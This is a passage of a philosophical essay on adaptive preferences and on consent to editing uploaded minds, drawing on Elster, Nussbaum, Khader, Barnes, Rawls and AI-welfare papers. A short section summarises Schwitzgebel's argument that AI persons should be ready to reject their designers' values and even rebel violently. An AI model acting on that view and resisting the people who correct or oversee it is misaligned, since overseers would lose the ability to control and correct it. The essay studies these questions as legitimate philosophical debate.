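The standard example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who want society to satisfy people's wants. On their theory, keeping the fox from the grapes doesn't make him worse off, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

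In a preface to Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton argues that if people's wants adapted to everything, whatever we did would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them would give us no guidance. Human wants don't adapt that completely, but an operator who could edit them precisely might make an uploaded person satisfied with almost anything.

Elster objects that the fox's preference changed through a process that worked "behind his back". If the fox had noticed that the grapes were out of reach and deliberately cultivated a taste for sweeter fruit lower down, Elster would call it character planning, which he doesn't think is bad in the same way. Stoics and Buddhists do something similar when they train themselves to want only what the world offers. Elster warns that such planning has limits, because people can't reach some states by aiming at them. An insomniac who tries hard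 to fall asleep, for example, stays awake. An edit could get round many of these limits, since a technician would make the change without the person having to try.

Elster also considers whether a preference would survive a change in the options. In Nussbaum's summary of him in *Women and Human Development*, someone who prefers whichever of the city or the country he is living in has adaptive preferences, because they change when he moves. Someone who has learned from experience that he hates mud will probably go on preferring the city wherever he lives. So if the fox wanted the grapes again as soon as somebody lowered the vine, we could infer that he had disliked them only because they were out of reach.

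This test can go wrong in both directions. A fox who had deliberately trained himself to like low-hanging fruit might also go back to grapes when he could reach them, although nothing was wrong with his training. A preference can also outlast the limit that produced it, through habit or fear. In an uploaded person, the preference might last because an editor made it permanent.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never clearly distinguishes adaptation from planning. Having causes doesn't set adaptation apart, because planning has causes too. Being unconscious doesn't either, because people rarely consciously decide to want food or sleep. Nor is it enough that a planner follows her preferences about her own preferences, since these may also be adaptive. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who hates washing the dishes but wishes she had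 no such disobedient desires. She may wish this only because her society offers so little to independent-minded women.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that what explains the preference could not explain it if the person knew about it. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, people in the audience may want ice cream without knowing why. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises he believes it only because he can't reach them. By contrast, a planner can know exactly why her wants have changed.

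### Three people in a walled village

Suppose an operator runs a virtual seaside village with four streets, a beach and a good library. Residents can't leave, have visitors or send messages out. Three uploaded people, Walter, Nadia and Felix, arrive wanting to leave. Walter stops asking to leave after a couple of years, starts studying tide pools and slowly grows content. After two miserable years, Nadia decides she will never get out and asks a technician to edit her so that she likes the village. The operator edits Felix one night without asking him, and he wakes up content. In their twelfth year, all three say they are happy and don't want to go anywhere else.

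Walter is the one who resembles the fox. He now says that he never cared for travelling, though he used to go abroad every summer, and he doesn't know that the locked gate changed his mind. If the operator opened the gate, he might leave at once. He might also stay because all his friends live in the village, but that wouldn't show that he had been free to choose the village.

Nadia seems to be planning her character. She knew what she wanted, knew she couldn't have it, and openly chose to want something else. Colburn says that even a person who fails to change her own wants and turns to an expert in covert methods is planning her character, because she made the decision openly. But unlike a Stoic who makes peace with growing old, Nadia is adjusting to something that can be changed, since the operator could unlock the gate at any time. Colburn cites David Zimmerman's worry that Elster can't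 distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone with drastically reduced options deliberately gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. Nadia may be doing both, since she changes herself openly but needs to change only because somebody is wronging her.

Felix hasn't adapted to anything, since he still wanted to leave when he went to sleep and the operator could have made the same edit with the gate open. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from desires that someone else induces by manipulation. Colburn's idea of covert influence covers Felix as long as he doesn't know about the edit, but if the operator tells him, he may well stay content. The fox can't keep his opinion of the grapes once he learns where it came from, whereas Felix could keep his opinion of the village if the edit were good enough. Colburn leaves open whether covert influence is the only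 thing that undermines a person's independence, and Felix's case suggests that it isn't.

### Judging a preference by what it is for

Nussbaum thinks Elster is too suspicious of people who adjust to reality. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people give up ambitions like this without deliberate planning, and are probably better off for it. She would rather judge a preference by its object. Her central capabilities are the real opportunities a person needs for a decent human life, such as good health, bodily integrity, close attachments and the chance to plan one's own life. If someone has got used to going without one of these, their satisfaction shouldn't count against providing it.

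Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were more discontented and demanded clean water and electricity from the local government. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered, "We are cleaner now."

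The operator might object that such programmes are also a kind of brainwashing, and that anyone who shows Walter photographs of Lisbon is tampering with a happy man. Nussbaum wouldn't claim the programmes are neutral. She discusses videos that an Indian women's organisation made to show poor women what others like them had done. If the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, she says, nobody would call it progress. We approve of them because we already think self-respect and earning a living matter. Walter can also argue with the person who brings the photographs, or refuse to look at them, and Felix couldn't do either with his edit.

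By Nussbaum's standard, nothing Walter, Nadia or Felix says about liking the village is a reason to keep the gate locked. An inspector can therefore apply the standard without finding out how each of them became content, which is useful because the operator may have altered the records. Its weakness is that it treats the three cases alike. Felix has a complaint about what the operator did to his mind as well as about the locked gate, and the content of his preference doesn't reveal it.

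Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and the oppression of women, also thinks we need some idea of a good life. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), she argues against defining adaptive preferences as ones that people don't hold autonomously. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her later book, sets out her definition. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and if we believe they might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague. She thinks someone who wants to help should work out the details with the person concerned rather than arrive with a finished plan.

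Khader also describes mistakes that outsiders make. They may mistake a choice for a preference when the person is only making the best of a bad situation, or an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. They also overlook trade-offs that others have forced on people. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV may understand the danger but fear losing her income and physical safety if she refuses.

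It would be a mistake of this kind to say that Nadia prefers the village on the day she asks for the edit. She wants to leave, and she is choosing between two ways of staying. The reviewer wonders why Khader calls some preferences adaptive when the choices based on them are rational, since we could just say that the person chose under bad conditions. That seems the better description of Nadia before her edit. She prefers the village only once the technician has given her that preference.

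Khader's definition suits Walter best. A friend could talk to him about what he has given up, and a fortnight outside might change his mind. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* makes the related point that people in poverty may prefer better conditions even if they don't actively desire them. Walter doesn't long for the ferry, but he might choose it if someone offered him a ticket.

Her last condition works badly for Felix. If the operator edits him carelessly, a holiday might bring back his wish to leave, and his contentment would count as adaptive. If the operator edits him thoroughly, no argument or holiday will change his mind, and his contentment no longer fits the definition. Khader was writing for people who run development projects, where nobody can make a preference unchangeable. But anyone who used her definition to protect uploaded people would need to change it, because it is less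 likely to cover a skilled editor's work than a clumsy one's.

### Whether all preferences are adaptive

One objection is that circumstances shape nearly everything people want. Most people like the food they grew up with, fall in love with someone who lives nearby, and choose among the jobs they have heard of. If that makes their preferences suspect, hardly anyone has ever consented to anything, but if it doesn't, the operator may ask what makes Walter's preference for tide pools different.

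*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) grants that all preferences are adaptive in one sense, but reserves the term for those whose adaptation makes them unreliable. It proposes identifying them by both their content and their history. A preference to go without some central capability is unreliable if the person lacked that capability when she formed it. A nun who chose poverty when she could have had a career may own as little as a woman whose society never let her earn, but only the nun's preference is good evidence about whether earning matters. Walter's liking for the village resembles the second woman's preference, because he formed it behind a locked gate.

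The philosopher Donald Bruckner takes the objection further, arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He identifies these preferences by the person's own appraisal. A man who wanted to live by the sea, could only afford a house in the hills, and came to love the hills can be fully rational in preferring them. On this view, if a person examines her preference carefully and stands by it, we have good reason to honour a choice based on it.

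Walter might do quite well on Bruckner's test. If somebody reminded him of his summers abroad, he might admit that the gate probably changed him and still say that the tide pools have been the best work of his life. It would be arrogant to tell him he was wrong, just as it would be with the man in the hills. Nadia and Felix would stand by their preferences too, but the test depends on an appraisal that the editor hasn't touched, and an editor may have changed the judgement they use, as with devoted Ana.

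Perhaps the best response to the objection is to concede most of it. Adaptation isn't bad in itself, and people would be miserable without it. In the village, the operator wrongs Walter by keeping him locked in, and this would be just as wrong if Walter had never adapted and had spent all twelve years banging on the gate.

### Disbelieving people about their own lives

Calling a preference adaptive can also be a way of not listening to the person who holds it. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, makes this charge on behalf of disabled people, and *What are Adaptive Preferences?* sets out her argument against Nussbaum. If physical disability means lacking a central capability, then a disabled person who likes her life appears to prefer something worse, and a theorist can dismiss what she says as a coping mechanism. Her testimony could then never show that the theorist's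 list of central capabilities was wrong.

The mistake can do a lot of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* says the assumption that disability makes people badly off has played a part in decisions to deny life-saving treatment to disabled infants, and in healthcare rankings that value disabled lives less. *Disability, rationality, and justice* also describes the opposite danger, that people adapt to mistreatment and taking them at their word can leave an injustice in place.

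Barnes thinks we may distrust a preference when it results from a social wrong or from someone's bad treatment of the person, as when a kidnap victim grows fond of her captor. She considers a disability a fact about the person, like sex or sexuality, and we don't tell a gay man that he only thinks he likes being gay because he has no alternative. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* doubts that this distinction always works, because some conditions, such as chronic pain, take away central capabilities however well society treats the person. But it agrees with her that most disabled people's preferences are reliable. It argues that blind and deaf people have the capability to use their senses, and quotes a deafblind writer's description of a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life".

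Uploaded people could easily meet the disbelief that Barnes describes. A visitor with a biological body may assume that anyone who claims to like living as software is hiding their unhappiness. If Nadia says that she doesn't miss eating, the visitor may suspect that she stopped wanting food only because she can't have it. Barnes's argument suggests that he should believe her unless he has a particular reason not to, because having no stomach is a fact about her, not something the operator is doing to her.

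The operator is keeping her in with a locked gate, so Barnes's view allows us to doubt what all three residents say about not wanting to leave. Felix's edit is an even clearer case of bad treatment than the gate. But we should doubt only the statements that the bad treatment gives us reason to doubt. Felix may be perfectly reliable about whether the library is any good or whether the operator has started slowing him down. If inspectors ignored everything an edited person said, the operator could edit its most troublesome residents without fearing their complaints afterward.

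### Doubting a preference without overriding the person

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out that people who call a preference unreliable may mean that it is a poor guide to what would be good for the person, or that it is a poor guide to what others owe her. The economist Amartya Sen made famous a survey taken in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine, in which only 2.5% of widows called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more malnourished. A widow who gives her food to her children may have excellent reasons and understand her own interests very well, but her satisfaction does not justify the government in spending the health budget on widowers.

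The four philosophers mostly stop short of saying that somebody else may decide for a person with adaptive preferences. Nussbaum wants governments to provide capabilities and leave people free not to use them. For example, everyone should have enough to eat, but anyone may choose to fast. Khader would talk to the person and try to improve her conditions. Bruckner would honour a choice that she stands by on reflection, and Barnes would start by believing her. In the village, this means opening the gate and letting Walter stay on the beach if he likes.

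While the gate is locked, the operator can't treat Walter's contentment as permission to confine him. Even if Walter signed a form agreeing to stay, he would have had no other option. But if a well-meaning outsider wants to edit him so that he longs for the world again, and Walter, calm and capable, says no, the outsider has to accept his refusal. This holds even if the gate is the only reason he is content. Doubts about where his preference came from make it a weaker excuse for confining him, but they don't make it easier to justify editing him.

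Nadia's consent is harder to assess because she did ask for the edit. If the technician has no part in confining her, Nadia's request may well be valid. A prison doctor may give sleeping pills to an innocent prisoner who asks for them, and the prisoner's reason for asking doesn't make the doctor responsible for his imprisonment. The prisoner doesn't give up his claim to be released when he takes the pills, and Nadia likewise waives only her claim against the technician. If the operator makes the edit, it is using her confinement to remove her objection to being confined, which again raises the worry about coercion.

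The technician should also ask Nadia exactly what she wants to lose. A precise enough edit could remove her misery or her wish to leave without removing the other. Someone with a broken leg can take painkillers and still want the bone set. If Nadia became cheerful but still preferred to go, she could enjoy the beach while she had to stay and leave when the gate opened. Elster's question about what would happen if the option returned is more useful here than it was as a test, because the technician can ask it before the edit.

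The case would be different if nobody were keeping Nadia in the village. Suppose every network outside it had failed for good and no other machine could run her. She would then be more like someone who has to accept an incurable paralysis, and it would be much easier to honour her request to stop wanting to leave. Only she would gain from the change, and she would lose very little by it. It would be hard to tell her that she ought to keep longing for something she could never have.

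Felix never asked to be edited, and the operator shouldn't have edited him. His liking for the village doesn't justify keeping the gate locked, and neither does Walter's. But opening the gate may do Felix no good, because he may still choose to stay even after he is told about the edit, shown the ferry timetable and promised a home on another host.

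## Consent produced by the edit itself

An inspector can at least tell Felix what the operator did to him and ask what he thinks of it. Suppose Felix says it was the kindest thing anyone has ever done for him. The edit itself may have produced this answer, though the operator will want to count it as consent given afterward. A technician who could change how Felix felt about the village could also have changed how he would feel about being edited, perhaps with only a few more minutes' work.

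### Approval that an editor can add to any edit

Approval helps distinguish permitted edits from forbidden ones only if people would disapprove of some of the forbidden ones. A sufficiently skilled editor could prevent this disapproval by building approval into every edit. The editor could make Ana devoted to her host, or to her host's main rival, and glad of it in either case. The editor could also make her dread holidays and feel grateful to whoever stopped her wanting them. An edited person's approval therefore can't show that the edit was permissible.

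Judging an edit by whether the edited person approves of it afterwards makes approval a test of workmanship. A clumsy devotion edit would wrong Ana because she complained afterwards, while an expert one would not. Like a forgery law that covered only unconvincing banknotes, the test would excuse the most skilled work. It would have this fault even though technicians may, for a long time, be too unskilled to prevent every complaint.

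The argument doesn't show that all approval after an edit is worthless. Ana's "I don't mind" about the phone edit was her own opinion, though it came too late to be permission. It is hard to tell an opinion like that from manufactured consent.

### Rawls's converts

In section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls considers the similar problem of when we may decide for someone who can't decide for herself, such as a child or a person with a serious injury. He thinks we must be able to argue that once she develops or recovers her powers of reason, she will agree that we did the best thing for her. But he adds that her eventual acceptance is far from sufficient.

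Rawls imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Somebody subjects them, against their wishes, to a psychological process that converts each to the other's view. Both eventually come to "accept conscientiously their new beliefs". Rawls says we are still not permitted to do this to them.

Suppose one of the two converts starts as a Catholic and the other as an atheist. If later acceptance justified the process, it would justify making the Catholic an atheist and the atheist a Catholic in January, then turning them both back in June. They would sincerely accept each change afterward, so their acceptance gives us no reason to prefer either change to leaving them alone.

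Rawls therefore adds two conditions. We may override someone for her own good only if her reason or will has evidently failed, and we must be guided by principles of justice and by what we know of her more permanent aims. If we know too little about her, we should go by what people want whatever their other aims, such as liberty and income.

He derives these conditions from the original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it or what they will believe. Someone at that meeting might well let others restrain her if she loses her reason. But she wants to protect her deepest beliefs, whatever they turn out to be, so she would not permit "assaults on one's convictions and character" merely because she would consent later. This also answers a Catholic who thinks he is saving the atheist's soul, because at the meeting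 he wouldn't know which of the two he would be.

The devotion edit would fail both conditions if the company imposed it on Ana. Her loneliness isn't a failure of reason, and loving her host isn't one of her lasting aims. Felix's edit fails too, since wanting to leave a locked village isn't irrational. The craving edit does serve aims Ana has had for years. But if she refuses it on Friday with her reason intact, Rawls's conditions don't allow the technician to overrule her for her own good. The technician could then rely only on her Monday instruction.

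### Whether the approval came through her reasoning

Carter adapted one of her cases from the same pages of Rawls. Her exception for consent obtained by "warping" the subject's preferences clearly seems to cover the devotion edit. But "warping" needs explaining, because it implies a standard for what preferences should be, and nobody knows what Ana's should be.

Chwang needs an exception too, because critics say that his defence of later consent would permit mind control. He imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting, after the event, to things the scientist has done to them. Chwang first compares the bystanders to patients who keep changing their minds, and says that the opinion someone had before the brainwashing surely counts for more than the one she had after it. That answer covers Felix, but not people who never had an earlier opinion, such as children whose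 parents bring them up in a cult. Chwang credits Haley Richmond, who writes on the philosophy of education, with pointing out that ordinary parents do something similar when they restrict their children and also teach them the values by which the children later approve of the restrictions.

So Chwang considers how the consent came about. Brainwashing "short-circuits the subject's own mind", producing consent by skipping the person's rational processes. By contrast, a pedestrian who has been dragged off an unsafe bridge still has to think about whether he minds. Chwang notes that earlier consent also needs an exception for brainwashing, since nobody may brainwash a patient into agreeing to next week's operation. He doesn't work out which routes to consent are acceptable, but says that consent theorists must eventually do so.

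Comparing several ways a person might come to love the company helps show what his idea can do. A recruiter might persuade her by describing its pension scheme and its charity work. She can check and dispute these claims, so if she is later glad that she listened, her approval came through her own reasoning. But recruiters also flatter people, repeat slogans and choose an evening when their target is lonely, so persuasion can partly bypass a person's reasoning.

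Or she might have grown up with parents who worked for the company and taught her its songs. A three-year-old has little reasoning to bypass, so Chwang's test barely applies to her early years. Whether she could question the songs later seems more important. If her parents encouraged her to ask why, and sent her to school with children from other families, she might well turn against the company at sixteen, which a cult tries to prevent.

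A drug can change how someone thinks and feels without going through her reasoning, but she can still use her reasoning to decide whether she approves of the change. A patient who recovers on an antidepressant and says she is glad she took it has usually thought about it. She remembers being depressed, and she judges her recovery by things she cared about all along. If a doctor gave her a love potion that made her adore him, she would approve of that too, but only because the potion had made her adore him.

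Every edit changes a person by means other than argument, so we should ask how the edit led to her approval. The craving edit resembles the antidepressant because Ana can judge it by the concern for sleep and money she had before the edit, while the devotion edit resembles the love potion.

A careful editor could get round this test too. Suppose the company gives Ana a false memory in which it paid for an operation that saved her sister's life, but doesn't change her values or her logic. She thinks about the memory, concludes that she owes the company a great deal, and gradually becomes devoted to it. Her reasoning is sound, but it starts from something the company made up. The company could also leave her mind alone and hold back her sister's messages until Ana was lonely enough to accept the devotion edit. It would then have manufactured her consent before the edit, again without bypassing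 her reasoning. To handle these cases, the test must also cover whether anyone who wanted her consent tampered with the facts she reasoned from.

### Present structure or past history

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a desire a person's own. On structural accounts such as Frankfurt's, it depends on how her desires fit together now. A man's craving is fully his own if he wholeheartedly endorses it, but not if he wishes he didn't have it. Frankfurt accepted that it makes no difference how the man came to endorse it. *Autonomy and Paternalism* (Phipps-Morgan 2012), an undergraduate thesis, sets out and adopts Gerald Dworkin's related view that an autonomous person reflects critically on her desires, can change them if she finds good reason to, and acts accordingly.

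A purely structural account is convenient because we can use it to tell whether a person is autonomous without investigating her childhood. But a devotion edit would easily satisfy it if the editor also removed any conflicting desires. Before the company's edit, Ana is torn between gambling and giving it up. Devoted Ana would be less divided, so she might count as more autonomous than unedited Ana.

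Historical accounts also consider how the person came to have her desires. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes Beth, a philosopher who works less hard than her dean would like. The dean has brainwashers secretly give her the values of a tireless colleague. Beth examines her new values and endorses them, just as the colleague endorses hers. Mele thinks the colleague has these values autonomously and Beth doesn't, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life. He makes an exception for people who arrange such a change themselves, so the craving edit could still be compatible with autonomy.

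John Christman's account is historical too. In a passage that Phipps-Morgan quotes, he holds that an autonomous person's motives are "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". In later work he asks whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how she acquired it. This might work well for someone who learns that an advertiser has shaped her tastes. However, Felix might read the full log of his edit and feel no alienation, because the operator had made sure he wouldn't. Christman also requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, so Felix may still fail the test. But that failure would depend on what the operator did to him, since he would only approve again if asked how he feels about his history.

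The usual objection to historical accounts is that they lead to a regress. If a value is Ana's own only because she judged it worth having, she must have judged it by earlier values that were also her own. She must have judged those by still earlier ones, and so on back to infancy, but nobody chooses their first values.

According to Phipps-Morgan, the philosopher Joel Feinberg responds that a person can be self-determining without having created herself from nothing. He accepts that she needs at least a rudimentary character before she can choose a new one. In his account, a newborn contributes little to her own character except a slight bias from her genes and early surroundings, but she contributes more as she grows, and by adulthood she is largely in charge of it.

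Another way to stop the regress is to rule out certain bad histories instead of requiring a good one. Ana didn't choose her first values, but her parents didn't have to remove other values to make room for them. When the company makes her devoted, it replaces the values of a grown woman whom it could have asked. This explains why her childhood is less troubling than the edit, although she controlled neither.

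### Emma and the start-up problem

Some minds might have no earlier values for an editor to replace. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, a fictional emulation built in 2080. A company called OpenMind creates her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, rather than from one person's. It sets many of her parameters to the average, then makes changes by trial and error until she can think coherently.

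At first Emma has almost nothing that could be called beliefs or desires. Once she has some, OpenMind puts her in staged situations to find out what she values, often tricking her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes a choice OpenMind dislikes, it erases her memory, alters her parameters and tests her again. If she starts to believe it is wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. By the end she holds the values OpenMind wants, and they feel authentic to her.

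Bradley and Saad question whether Emma's consent could justify OpenMind's treatment of her. They see a start-up problem, because OpenMind would need her consent to begin the process that makes her willing to give it. They also doubt that her consent could be informed, since OpenMind has to deceive her to test her properly. And her mind changes so much along the way that agreeing at one stage doesn't guarantee that she would agree at the next.

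Bradley and Saad also think OpenMind would need unusually good evidence that Emma had consented, because the treatment would ordinarily harm a person severely and isn't mainly for her benefit. They compare this with medicine, where donating a kidney to a stranger requires much stronger evidence of consent than routine treatment for the patient's own good. The same reasoning would apply to the devotion edit, which the company wants for its own benefit.

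Ana's host has an advantage over OpenMind because Ana exists before the edit, so the host can ask her. But the host could recreate the start-up problem by working in steps. Suppose it offers her a small free edit to make her more trusting, and she accepts because she finds suspicion tiring. A week later it offers her the devotion edit, and she accepts that too, but the first edit produced her agreement to the second. To avoid this, the host would have to explain the whole sequence to unedited Ana and get her consent to all of it before changing anything.

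### Creating a willing mind and overwriting another

The start-up problem might not arise if OpenMind could make a mind that was willing from its first moment. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends making servants like this. He imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order, and argues that it is permissible to order people who want above all else to serve us. According to Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Petersen requires that the servants enjoy their work and that their desires be strong and coherent enough to survive good reflection. They would then be rather like a human employee who really enjoys washing dishes.

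Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. The case they find hardest is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first thought is to fly into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission that will destroy it. It knows its makers gave it this desire, and it joyfully regards the mission as a free choice that expresses its deepest values.

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare Sun Probe with Second Probe, which has robot parents, goes to robot school and gradually decides to become a solar scientist. It makes the same dive for the same reasons, and the two probes may differ only in their memories. On a purely structural account, they are equally autonomous. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe is more autonomous because it had time to consider other ways of life. They suggest that Sun Probe's desires have "the wrong kind of history", and that any mind with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values should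 have a real chance to explore others.

Schwitzgebel and Garza hesitate over Sun Probe because its mission is worthwhile. They are more confident that it would be wrong to create a talking cow that longs to be eaten, or a robot butler who adopts all his owner's opinions. These creatures fail to appreciate their own worth. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame whoever designed the cow's desires, and one might say the same about devoted Ana. They add that if the butler's owner changes his mind for no good reason, the butler has to change his too. Devoted Ana might have the same problem, because if another firm bought the company next year, it would also gain a good deal of control over what she wanted.

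Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* that self-respecting people should be ready to reject others' values, and even to rebel violently if others oppress them enough. He thinks designing people who delight in serving us would be morally equivalent to creating a race of slaves.

Bostrom and Shulman are more permissive. They hold that designing an AI with particular motivations isn't generally wrong. Like Rawls, they ask for approval but don't treat it as enough. They want designers to make minds that are likely to approve of having been created, but to avoid making minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. They say the second rule helps guard against "engineered consent to misery".

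*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) asks whether there is something wrong with engineering a new mind's preferences to ensure that it consents. Many people would object to parents who did this to a child by editing genes, partly because it bypasses the child's own mind and will. The paper suggests that digital minds may differ in two ways. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and there may be no obvious default to leave in place. And an engineered child might have deeper inclinations that clash with the engineered ones, whereas programmers might be able to build a mind without such conflicts.

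Neither difference helps the company that wants to edit Ana. The obvious default is to leave her as she is. Her older values also clash with devotion, and the company could avoid that conflict only by removing them too. So even if Petersen is right about the Person-o-matic, the company may not overwrite Ana. No earlier version of the servant loses anything when someone presses the button, but Ana already has a claim against interference and a sister she doesn't want to stop caring about.

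Bradley and Saad distinguish Emma from Sun Probe and Petersen's servants because, in her case, creating and overwriting differ by degree. OpenMind can't install her values at the start, so it has to shape them over a long period of training. It is still creating her while it turns a jumble of averaged scans into something that can think, but by the time it deletes her belief about human domination, it is overwriting someone who disagrees with it.

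### What approval is worth as evidence

Even if approval can't authorise an edit, it may be evidence that the edit was good. Suppose a good edit is one that serves the values the person had beforehand, and an inspector thinks an edit is as likely to be good as bad. She then asks the edited person whether he approves.

How much she can learn from his answer depends on how often people approve of bad edits. Suppose 95% of people approve after a good edit and 20% after a bad one. Out of 100 good edits and 100 bad ones, 115 would be approved, and 95 of those would be good. The chance that an approved edit is good is therefore 95/115, or about 83%. The table compares this with the chance when editors are better at producing approval.

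| Approve after a good edit | Approve after a bad edit | Chance the edit was good if he approves | Chance the edit was good if he disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |

The first row might describe edits that leave most of a person's judgement alone, as the craving edit should. In the last row, the editor is so skilled that people approve equally often whatever has happened to them, so hearing their answer leaves the inspector at the 50% she started with.

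In the middle row, the inspector learns almost nothing if the person approves, because 90 of the 100 people with bad edits also approve. Only 11 of the 200 people disapprove, and 10 of them have had bad edits, so if he disapproves, the chance that his edit was good falls to 9%. Dissent can therefore be much more informative than approval when an editor is good at producing approval but not perfect.

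The inspector still can't just wait for complaints, because in the middle row she would miss nine out of ten bad edits. She would do better to ask many people who had received the same edit. Suppose the edit is either good for all of them or bad for all of them, and they answer independently. If 50 people all approve, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to about 99%, because a bad edit would almost certainly have produced at least one complaint.

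This calculation works only if bad edits still produce more complaints than good ones. If the company improves its technique until it reaches the last row, 50 approvals are no better evidence than one. It could get there by changing how customers feel afterwards, without making any of its edits better for them. An inspector who relied on last year's complaint rates might then mistake the company's success at preventing complaints for an improvement in its edits.

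Dissent isn't always trustworthy either. A rival host that got hold of Ana's file could make her hate an edit that had only helped her, and the inspector would then be wrong to treat her complaint as evidence against the edit.

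## Checks using saved copies, trial periods and outside judges

If nobody can rely on what an edited person says about her edit, it would help to ask someone the edit hasn't changed. Doctors have done something like this with a living patient by turning off the device that had changed him.

### The patient who chose with the current off

The patient, a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease, had received electrodes deep in his brain three years earlier to relieve his symptoms with an electric current, a treatment called deep brain stimulation. Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues report in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) that the current made him manic and that a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, thought himself a great man, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to decide about his treatment. When doctors adjusted the current, his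 judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting in between both restored his judgement and adequately relieved his symptoms. According to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), the margin between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed.

The patient could live in a nursing home with his brain stimulation off, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move about and look after himself. His doctors judged him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose the stimulation and was legally committed to the ward, in accordance with his wishes.

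The case supports the view that a competent person can choose a future in which he won't be competent. It also resembles a Ulysses contract, since a manic man may well demand to leave the ward. But the doctors could restore his competence by turning off the current and then ask whether he still agreed, which nobody could do after a permanent edit.

The doctors asked him with the current off because he was competent then, but other patients are competent only with it on, so the case doesn't show that decisions should always be made in the unaltered state. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical epileptic patient, Margaret, who without stimulation has seizures and can't weigh a complex decision. The paper recommends that doctors try the other setting whenever a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity.

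We can't use capacity to choose between Ana and devoted Ana, because both have it. Ruth, another of Meier and D'Sa's invented patients, is a closer match to their case. She has bowel cancer as well as Parkinson's, and she is competent with the current on or off, but it lowers her mood. She prefers a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place when the current is on, but feels able to face a harder one that might remove it when the current is off. Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to settle such a conflict. Doctors could follow the answer Ruth gives on her usual setting, her latest answer or her earliest one. They could also show her the reasons she gave on the other setting and ask again, or redesign the treatments until she picks the same one on both settings.

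Meier and D'Sa don't choose among their rules, and several would be little use to Ana. Her latest answer favours the devotion edit, her earliest may not, and a rule that follows her usual setting favours whichever Ana has been running longer. Showing her the other Ana's reasons might help, but Meier and D'Sa warn that a patient always reads such reasons on one setting or the other, so she has no neutral standpoint. Redesigning the offer looks more promising, because both Anas might be content with an edit that made her less shy and left her to find her own friends.

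### Asking a saved copy

Unlike Ruth, who can be on only one setting at a time, an uploaded person can exist in two versions at once. This allows a new check where people would otherwise rely on hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would have agreed to if asked.

Doctors often give blood to an unconscious patient on the grounds that she would have agreed. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two reasons to doubt that what she would have agreed to matters. First, consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Second, whatever would have led her to agree, such as wanting to live, seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

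To answer the second doubt, Enoch compares the patient who would have agreed to treatment with an unconscious Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Survival might be equally good for both women, yet treating the Christian Scientist is harder to justify. The difference is that the other patient would have agreed, whether out of fear of death or to finish a philosophy paper.

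Enoch concedes part of the first doubt by separating two things people want from consent. They want to live by their deepest commitments, and they want the final say over certain matters even when nothing deep is at stake. A daughter who worries about her father's health may refuse to pass him the salt at dinner. Once he insists, what he would have said in a more prudent mood is irrelevant. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can protect people's deep commitments but can't replace their final say. So if the company proved that Ana would have agreed to an edit, it would have shown only that the edit suited her. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking.

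A court could question a saved copy instead of relying on a guess, though this is an extrapolation from Enoch's argument. Suppose the company made Ana devoted a year ago without asking her, and a court has a copy saved the night before. The court runs the copy, shows her how the devoted Ana has lived since, and asks what she thinks. Ana's sister could only guess at the answer, but the copy has Ana's old values and can ask questions before answering.

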